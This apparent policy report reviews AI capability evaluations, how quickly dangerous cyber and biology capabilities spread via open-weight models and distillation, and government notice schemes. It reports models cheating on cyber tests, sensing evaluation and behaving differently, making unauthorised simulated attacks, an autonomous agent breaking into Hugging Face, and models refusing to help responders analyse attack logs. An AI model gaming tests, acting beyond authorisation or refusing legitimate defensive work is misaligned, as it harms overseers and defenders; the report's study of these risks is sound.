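### Biology, chemistry, autonomy and persuasion

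AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 models. Several areas in the report have no doubling time.

#### Biology and chemistry

AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended questions in each of the two subjects and compared their scores with those of people with PhDs or equivalent experience. In biology, models scored about 40 per cent below the experts in 2022. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best were about 60 per cent ahead. The experts averaged only 38 per cent in biology, so a score 60 per cent higher is still only about 61 per cent.

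Models also got better at giving practical help. They first beat experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in mid-2024, and at troubleshooting them from photographs in mid-2025. In late 2024, they began writing feasible protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them could work. But models still struggled to complete the whole design of a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering.

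Tests like these measure what a model knows, but a government also needs to know whether the model helps people do something they could not do before. To find out, an uplift study gives some participants an AI model and others only the internet. In one study, people without expertise wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

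Odds are easily mistaken for success rates. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that 54 per cent of the AI group succeeded, not 94 per cent. After writing a protocol, a person still has to obtain the materials and carry out the steps. AISI reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding does not prove that the model caused the difference, because more determined participants may also have used it more.

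In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI models can rebuild specialised biological software from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original software would give less protection.

#### Autonomy

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40 per cent.

AISI also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. The success rate on 11 simplified tasks rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent in summer 2025. The best models were good at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged that these models would probably fail in real conditions.

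Governments need to measure what a model can do separately from what it tends to do without instructions, because a rise in capability does not show whether the model has become more or less likely to misuse it. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

#### Persuasion

AISI measured people's political attitudes before and after they talked with a model. Larger models changed attitudes more, and training a model to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

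In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones.

None of this measures the danger to infrastructure very directly, because changing someone's opinion of a tax policy is a different task from convincing a water company's employee to hand over a password. AISI has since developed a way to test how much text-based models can help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which is closer to what a bank or water regulator needs to know.

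### Comparing progress between areas

A minister with a limited budget will want to know which of these capabilities is improving fastest, but their rates of progress can't be compared directly because they are measured in different units. Researchers measure cyber progress in minutes of expert work, biology scores relative to those of PhD holders, and persuasion in percentage points of changed opinion.

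Percentage scores are not a reliable measure of how fast a capability is improving. The size of a rise depends on which tasks the testers included. If most are of similar difficulty, a small improvement can let a model solve many more at once, raising its score from, say, 5 to 60 per cent. Scores also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so progress appears to slow as models approach that limit, even if they are improving as quickly as before. A time horizon has no maximum, but it only makes sense where longer tasks are harder. That may not be true of persuasion, for example, because convincing someone in two minutes may be harder than doing it in an hour.

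A more defensible comparison looks at how long models took to go from beginner level to matching human experts on realistic work, and at what happens when people use the models or the models work alone in realistic conditions. The table gives AISI's results for both.

| Area | Progress towards expert level | Evidence closer to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Rarely completed apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and completed a first expert-level task in 2025 | Models broke into a well-secured simulated network without help in 2026 |
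| Biology and chemistry | About 40 per cent below experts on biology questions in 2022, and ahead of them in early 2024 | A model greatly improved non-experts' chances of writing a feasible protocol |
| Autonomy | Completed under 5 per cent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023, and over 40 per cent in mid-2025 | Weak at the later stages of simplified self-copying tasks |
| Persuasion | AISI gives no comparison with expert persuaders | Models changed political attitudes, but AISI did not test attacks on operators |

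On the first kind of evidence, cyber and biology capabilities have improved at a surprisingly similar pace. In both fields, models took about two years to go from well below experts to matching them on at least some tasks. The comparison is rough because answering questions is easier to test than breaking into a computer, and completing one expert-level task is not the same as matching an expert overall.

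Cyber and biology differ on the second kind of evidence. In cyber, models have since carried out long attacks by themselves, and every recent test shows further rapid improvement. In biology, the evidence concerns advice and instructions, and someone still has to do the physical work. Ranking cyber first and biology second for speed is therefore reasonable. Autonomy is harder to rank, partly because it overlaps with cyber. A model that attacks a network for 15 hours is also demonstrating autonomy. Persuasion should stay unranked until there are better tests.

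The ranking has a gap at the top because AISI's tests on Zero Energy did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An uplift study could compare teams of moderately skilled people attacking a range with and without a model. If the model helped these teams far more than it helped experts, the number of dangerous attackers could grow quickly even if the best attackers gained little.

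Uplift studies take time to organise, and a newer model may be available before the results are ready. A government can run quick automated tests on every important model and save uplift studies for areas where those tests show a large change. It should repeat each study with the same tasks and similar participants, since a single result shows how much a model helps but not how fast that help is increasing.

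### Keeping the tests useful

Zero Energy shows how quickly a test can become too easy. AISI took five months to prepare it, longer than the 4.7 months it had estimated time horizons take to double. If a team designs a test to be just too hard for today's models, new models may be able to solve it by the time it is ready. Testers therefore need to start work on tasks several doublings beyond the current frontier.

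When every model passes, testers can still learn something from how much money and time success takes. On Zero Energy, both newest OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, but the median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore try more than twice as many attacks with the newer model.

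Harder tests also need better human comparisons. AISI has only a few timed results for its six longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. If every estimate were too long by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change, but an error in only the long tasks would distort it. For example, if work that AISI lists as eight hours really takes four, a model that appears to have improved from 16 minutes to eight hours has made one doubling fewer than it seems.

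Fixing this is expensive. Having five experts each attempt 20 tasks of 12 hours would take up to 1,200 hours, and operators also need those experts for defence. But a government can reuse the results for every later model, and several governments could share the cost.

Scores can be too high as well as too low. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an attack it did not carry out, so testers need to read the records of what it did. AISI has also seen a few models detect that they were being tested and behave differently.

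A useful summary of these results for officials gives the success rate, the token budget, the number of long tasks, which defences were missing, and whether the test was still hard enough to measure the model. If the test was too easy, officials should hear that immediately, even though nobody can yet give them a new doubling time. In May 2026, the most important result for a water or power company was that two models had reached the limit of what AISI's cyber tasks could measure.

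## Estimating how much time defenders have

A capability can exist at one company before everyone can use it for attacks. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, but OpenAI's ordinary customers get the model with those safeguards on and cannot download it. A water company is in much greater danger once criminals can run an equally capable model without such safeguards.

The adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The notice period can be shorter. A government that hears of a capability two months late has lost two months of the buffer. If a hostile state steals the model in its first week, the notice period for attacks by that state is over, even though most criminals may have to wait months for the capability.

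### How a capability spreads

Hostile actors can obtain a capability in several ways:

- Public release. A developer sells access to its model over the internet. It can monitor customers and ban them, but some will find ways around the safeguards.
- Rival developers. Another company trains a model with the same abilities, perhaps with weaker safeguards or in a country that does not require any.
- Open-weight models. A developer publishes a model with the capability for anyone to download.
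- Distillation. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than discovering how to build the same abilities.
- Theft and leaks. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama, which leaked online a week after Meta started giving it to researchers on request.

Falling costs speed up most of these routes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the price of simulated attacks that use 100 million tokens. An attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two models got about equally far. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro completed fewer steps, but an attempt cost only $1.19.

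Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines the routes by adding their rates, which works if the routes are independent. A route's rate is one divided by its average wait. Suppose a gang would wait ten years on average to steal a model, two years for a rival developer's model that it could misuse, and one year for an open-weight model. The rates are 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per year, which add up to 1.6, so the gang would wait seven and a half months on average for the first of the three.

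Making theft impossible would lengthen that wait by only about two weeks, to eight months. Preventing the open-weight release would lengthen it to 20 months. Theft might be the fastest route for a state with skilled spies, in which case better security at AI companies would add the most time.

Attackers also need the hardware to run a model they have downloaded. Moonshot, another Chinese company, recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running its open-weight model Kimi K3. A gang without that hardware would have to rent it or wait for a smaller model.

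### The case for adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner set out the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to proposals to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely.

Toner bases her argument on two trends in cost. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. She says a task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

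Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model good enough for that task, which may be much weaker than the best available. As the computing power required for that level of ability falls, controls on it would have to cover more people and smaller computers each year. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

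Toner concludes that governments should treat the delay as time to prepare. They could help infrastructure operators rework their security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best available models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Governments can also gain more time by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier or by modestly delaying their spread. Toner supports such limited delays and objects only to making permanent restriction the main strategy.

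Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. AISI's experiments with token budgets make this plausible, since a larger budget alone can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon.

The buffer also gives little protection against a state that gets the capability before it is widely available. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. This account is second-hand, and Booz Allen sells cyber services. But the NCSC links most recent incidents affecting British infrastructure to states, so operators cannot assume that criminals with downloaded models will be the first to attack them.

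Defenders can also waste the time they have by making decisions and repairs too slowly. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that tells government and infrastructure defenders about flaws found with AI. Commey points out that the announcement included no figures on how quickly defenders repair these flaws. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the available time defenders are using.

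### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a reasonable estimate of how much time defenders have against a criminal gang that cannot steal or build a model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag using a general capability score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

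Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag keeps growing until the next strong open-weight release, so a figure quoted without a date can be misleading.

In Raschka's results, the lag rose and fell rather than declining steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December 2026. Companies may have reached each score earlier with private models. If so, the buffer was longer, but a government could have used the extra time only if the company had told it.

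Infrastructure operators need to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in carrying out cyberattacks, which can be quite different from the general lag. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened.

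#### The example of Kimi

Moonshot's models show how quickly a cyber lag can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. A reader might have concluded from these results that Moonshot was far behind on hacking, even though its model was only about three months behind overall.

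Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so removing the material offset less than a fifth of the improvement.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. They performed about equally well. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi's weights came out about five months later. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

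#### Choosing a figure to plan with

Other estimates vary with the test. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a separate analysis by Barry for Epoch, used a combined cyber score on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
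|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated attacks on better-secured networks | About 5 months |
| Barry | Combined cyber score | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the variation may come from developers preparing their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. But in evaluations by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models at finding flaws and investigating attacks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*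 (2026).

Four to seven months is a sensible planning range for cyberattacks. If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was already testing in September 2026, an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. This projection is based on past lags, and one unusually good model could make it wrong.

The lag may also shrink further. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given time horizon on software tasks about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that this horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is unlikely if open-weight developers owe much of their progress to copying closed models, because copying becomes less useful as the gap narrows.

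### How much distillation explains

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models by extracting billions of tokens from them since at least late 2024. The three American agencies say these companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese customers.

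The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. They accept that distillation can be a legitimate research method, but object to its scale here and to the unauthorised access. It is uncertain how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. Axios reports that Graphistry's researchers raised the possibility that GLM-5.2 is an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If true, that would help explain how Z.ai caught up so quickly.

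Moonshot's test results do not settle the question either. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been strong in general but weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and similar subjects. Within about three months, Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking. Moonshot might have distilled different material or made progress of its own, and test scores cannot show which. Training similar models with and without the distilled outputs would provide better evidence.

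The answer affects how much time a government could gain by helping AI companies block distillation. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese developers' progress, blocking it could lengthen the buffer considerably. If they could make most of the same progress without it, the gain would be small. A ministry should therefore not delay protective work in the hope that a crackdown will provide more time.

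### The chance of finishing within a private window

A developer can also give selected defenders more time by sharing a model with them before releasing it to the public. Commey calculates how often such a private window would work. It works only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before adversaries acquire an equivalent capability by another route. In the inequality R < N, the notice period N ends at whichever of those two events comes first.

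Let m be the rate at which defenders finish, a the rate at which adversaries acquire the capability, and t the length of the window. If both times follow an exponential distribution, the probability of success is

m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)t))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

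Suppose defenders need six months on average and adversaries need 12. Then m is 1/6 per month, a is 1/12, and the first factor is two thirds. For a one-month window the second factor is about 0.22, which gives a 15 per cent chance of success. The table compares this case with two ways of improving the odds.

| Average times | 1-month window | 3-month window | 6-month window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
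| Defenders 6 months, adversaries 12 | 15% | 35% | 52% | 67% |
| Defenders 3 months, adversaries 12 | 27% | 57% | 73% | 80% |
| Defenders 6 months, adversaries 24 | 15% | 37% | 57% | 80% |

Even if the developer never released the model, defenders in the first case would succeed only 67 per cent of the time. With a three-month window, making defenders twice as fast raises their chance of success from 35 to 57 per cent. Making adversaries twice as slow raises it only to 37 per cent, because adversaries who need a year on average will seldom succeed within three months. When the window is short, spending money to deploy defences faster is likely to achieve more than putting further obstacles in attackers' way.

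Even a long window can fail most of the time. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, so a one-year window works only 11 per cent of the time.

#### Checking the assumptions

The exponential distribution simplifies the mathematics but describes operators' work poorly. It implies that a team that started yesterday is as likely to finish next week as one that started five months ago, whereas real deployments have a minimum length. If protection always took exactly six months, a three-month window would fail every time, instead of working 35 per cent of the time. A seven-month window would work 61 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 55 per cent the formula gives.

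The assumption of a constant rate for adversaries is also doubtful. A new open-weight model gives thousands of people the same capability on the same day, so their chances of acquiring it may be low for months and then jump. Commey treats acquisition by different groups as independent, which rules out shared events of this kind.

The formula describes a single deployment, but many essential services depend on several organisations. Suppose three suppliers must all finish, each working independently and needing six months on average, while adversaries need 12. The chance that all three suppliers finish within a three-month window is then only about 5 per cent. A government that is given a 35 per cent estimate should ask whether it applies to one company or to the whole service.

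Commey's model also does not account for fixes that fail or for leaks from the selected defenders. Leaks matter more as the group grows, because each new recipient is another possible source of theft. The model also assumes that adversaries either have a capability or lack it, although an AI model that can find flaws may be unable to carry out a whole attack.

Nobody has measured the two rates. The lag of open-weight models gives only a rough estimate of how long adversaries will take, because a state may steal a model sooner and a gang may need extra months to learn to use one. The formula is most useful for comparing options, such as a longer window against faster deployment, and planners should not use its percentages as forecasts.

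### When restriction delays defenders more than attackers

Withholding a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Commey compares how long each group would have access to an equivalent model while the original stays restricted, giving more weight to earlier access. Skilled adversaries have an advantage over defenders when they find substitutes faster, which Commey calls "access inversion".

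With d as the rate at which excluded defenders find a substitute and r as the discount rate, which sets how much more early access counts, the condition is

a/(a + r) > d/(d + r)

This holds exactly when a is greater than d. The discount rate changes the size of the adversaries' advantage but not who has it.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, skilled adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute for a restricted model, and defenders take about 1.43 years. After a year of restriction, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute, compared with 50 per cent for the defenders. An intelligence agency might steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, whereas a small water company would probably have neither the skill nor the legal right to do so.

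Access inversion does not prove that the developer should release the model, because restriction may still delay skilled adversaries. It can also have a much greater effect on unskilled attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping the model restricted, giving defenders a head start, and publishing the weights with or without safeguards. Each policy was best in some cases. Permanent restriction was best in 18 per cent of them, but that share fell to 8 per cent with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32 per cent with a wider one. A government cannot choose a policy from this comparison alone, but can use it to identify what it would need to find out.

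An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions on AI models can slow defenders down. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later identified the main driver as one of its internal research models, which it was running with reduced safeguards. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse records of the attack, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, running on their own computers, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

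Commey cautions that one incident cannot show how often such refusals happen or how much difference GLM-5.2 made. It does show that an operator can subscribe to a powerful model and still be unable to use it in an emergency. Commey suggests that operators could keep a vetted model on their own computers, or that AI companies could create an emergency mode for responders whose identity they have checked. Operators would have to arrange and test either option before an attack.

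## Getting information from AI companies before release

The notice period starts when a government learns of a capability, and the company that trained the model nearly always knows first. Its staff test versions of the model during training, use it in their own work and often share it with selected customers before releasing it to the public. Any of these stages can reveal a dangerous capability.

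OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. Anyone who relied on the card learned only then what OpenAI already knew about the model's cyber risks. According to the card, OpenAI tightened its controls after one of its internal models broke into Hugging Face in July. Soon afterwards, it judged that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In one test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in real software, which OpenAI was still reporting to the maintainers when it published the card.

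A government can find out sooner through voluntary agreements, reporting laws, outside evaluators who work inside the company, or its intelligence agencies.

### Voluntary testing agreements

CAISI relies on companies agreeing to give it access to unreleased models. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had renegotiated both and made new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

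The agreements let CAISI test versions with reduced safeguards, as JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* explains. This is useful because testing a model that refuses to attack a network reveals little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, where officials may be able to use secret intelligence about how hostile states operate.

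Companies can also benefit from what governments know. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI developers promised to manage severe risks and to be transparent with governments and others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the US government should help companies with tests that concern national security. A company can test whether its model writes a working attack, but an intelligence agency is better placed to judge whether the attack would be new to a foreign state.

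Voluntary agreements are limited because the company can delay access, offer a less capable version or withdraw. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the 2024 agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

AISI also relies on companies' cooperation, but it publishes many of its results. In its evaluation of GPT-5.5, AISI pointed readers to British preparations for a "vulnerability patch wave", a surge of urgent software repairs, according to Digital Watch. A water company could start planning from that. American operators have had less published information to use. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented a new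 executive order.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, repeats reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. According to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June.

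The final text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review with four parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
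3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, whose early access is meant partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers choose whether to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress to impose one lawfully. The order also set up the software-flaw clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

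The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. If a future model were no better at hacking than its predecessors but much better at helping people make a pathogen, the benchmark would not detect this, and hospitals would get no extra notice.

#### Who gets the 30 days

The order gives the federal government the 30 days before a developer shares its model with trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describes them as the 30 days before the model's public release.

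Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October. Under the order, the government could have the model from 2 August, 30 days before the banks and power companies. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government would get the model only on 1 September, the same day as those companies.

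The order therefore gives infrastructure operators none of the 30 days. Only selected operators get early access, and it begins when the government's period ends. The order also sets no minimum period, so a developer could grant two days and still be taking part.

A leaked copy of the May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The cut to 30 is a little smaller than it looks, because Gizmodo describes the 90 days as ending at the model's wider release, whereas the final order's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. The government could still get notice 90 days before public release, but only if trusted partners had the model for 60 days before the public did.

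Even the full 30 days adds only modestly to the notice period. If open-weight models match a new cyber capability four to seven months after its public release, a government that sees the model a month early has five to eight months' notice.

#### A finished framework that nobody can read

Agencies met the order's 1 August deadline for designing the voluntary framework. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold for covered models are secret. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House withheld it, and an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

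Officials presented the framework to invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and fewer employees would have access. Several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would be in charge.

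The framework excludes open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. Unless they are included, an American company could publish the weights of a dangerous model without coming under the framework.

In September, another *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported that companies were working largely from memory because officials had not let them scan or photograph the document. The companies still had basic questions, including how to engage the government, who would review the models and which models counted. One source summarised the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI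 could lose early access to American models, and operators in many countries could lose the results AISI publishes.

#### The gaps that Congress's researchers found

The Congressional Research Service examined the order in July, before agencies had finished the framework. It identified several gaps and risks:

- Major developers may decline to take part.
- The order does not define a covered frontier model, and agencies may set the criteria too narrowly.
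- The review may be too short to reveal a model's risks.
- Agencies have to use existing funds. The Treasury, for instance, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.
- It is unclear which organisations should do the technical work, such as building the benchmark, and with what resources.
- Collecting sensitive model details and threat information in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

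Shortages of money and staff are probably the most serious of these problems for infrastructure. Thirty days is enough for a well-equipped team to run automated tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network took less than a day on average. But people also have to read the test records for signs of cheating, work out which real systems are exposed and tell their owners.

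#### How the review has worked so far

The government began influencing releases before the framework existed. In June, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied and released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the partners got it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials but did not specify them.

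GPT-6 Astra was the framework's first major test after its completion. Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had not identified anything that needed changing. The Next Web (2026) points out that this is weak reassurance because the review is voluntary and the order gives officials no power to license models.

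The two cases might differ because the later review was less demanding, or because OpenAI had already fixed what officials would have objected to. OpenAI had strengthened Astra's safeguards on its own initiative after the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts come from the company under review, and officials have not published their findings on Astra. A better measure of success would be how many operators received a useful warning before 3 September.

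People also disagree about how voluntary the system is. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now comply out of fear, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. In July, a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted."

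Pressuring AI companies for information has mixed effects. A company that fears punishment is less likely to refuse a review, but it may also wait until it has fixed a problem before mentioning it, which gives infrastructure operators less notice.

### What the law requires companies to report

Unlike a voluntary scheme, which companies can leave at any time, a reporting law requires them to disclose information even when it is embarrassing. But many existing reporting duties begin only after something has gone wrong.

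California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This second requirement is one of the few that can reveal a danger before a model is released. However, the company writes the summary itself, and the state may not receive it until nearly three months after the assessment.

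From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

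The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will pass a threshold of training computation. Officials then know that a powerful model is coming, but not what it can do. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to more specific duties, including a two-day deadline for reporting incidents that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure.

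| Law | Information about capabilities | Information about incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, and a public report when a model is released | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework, which mainly describes the company's methods | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Similar to the other state laws |
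| EU AI Act | Notice of very large models, and under the code a report on each model's risks by its release | Without undue delay, or two days under the code if infrastructure is seriously disrupted |

A short reporting deadline is useful only if the event counts as an incident. Axios reported in September that the state laws did not capture what happened at Hugging Face. California's definition, for example, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An AI agent that breaks into a company without hurting anyone can fall outside this definition, even though a power company would want to know about such an early warning sign.

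The report also has to reach the right government. A rule requiring companies to notify New York officials within 72 hours would not by itself have alerted Australia any sooner to the OpenAI model that accessed its government website.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed further rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two plans. OpenAI's plan calls for an evaluator without the power to block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Either plan could give officials evidence earlier than an incident report does.

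### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually had a limited time to test a model that the company chose to show them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives six staff of the research non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

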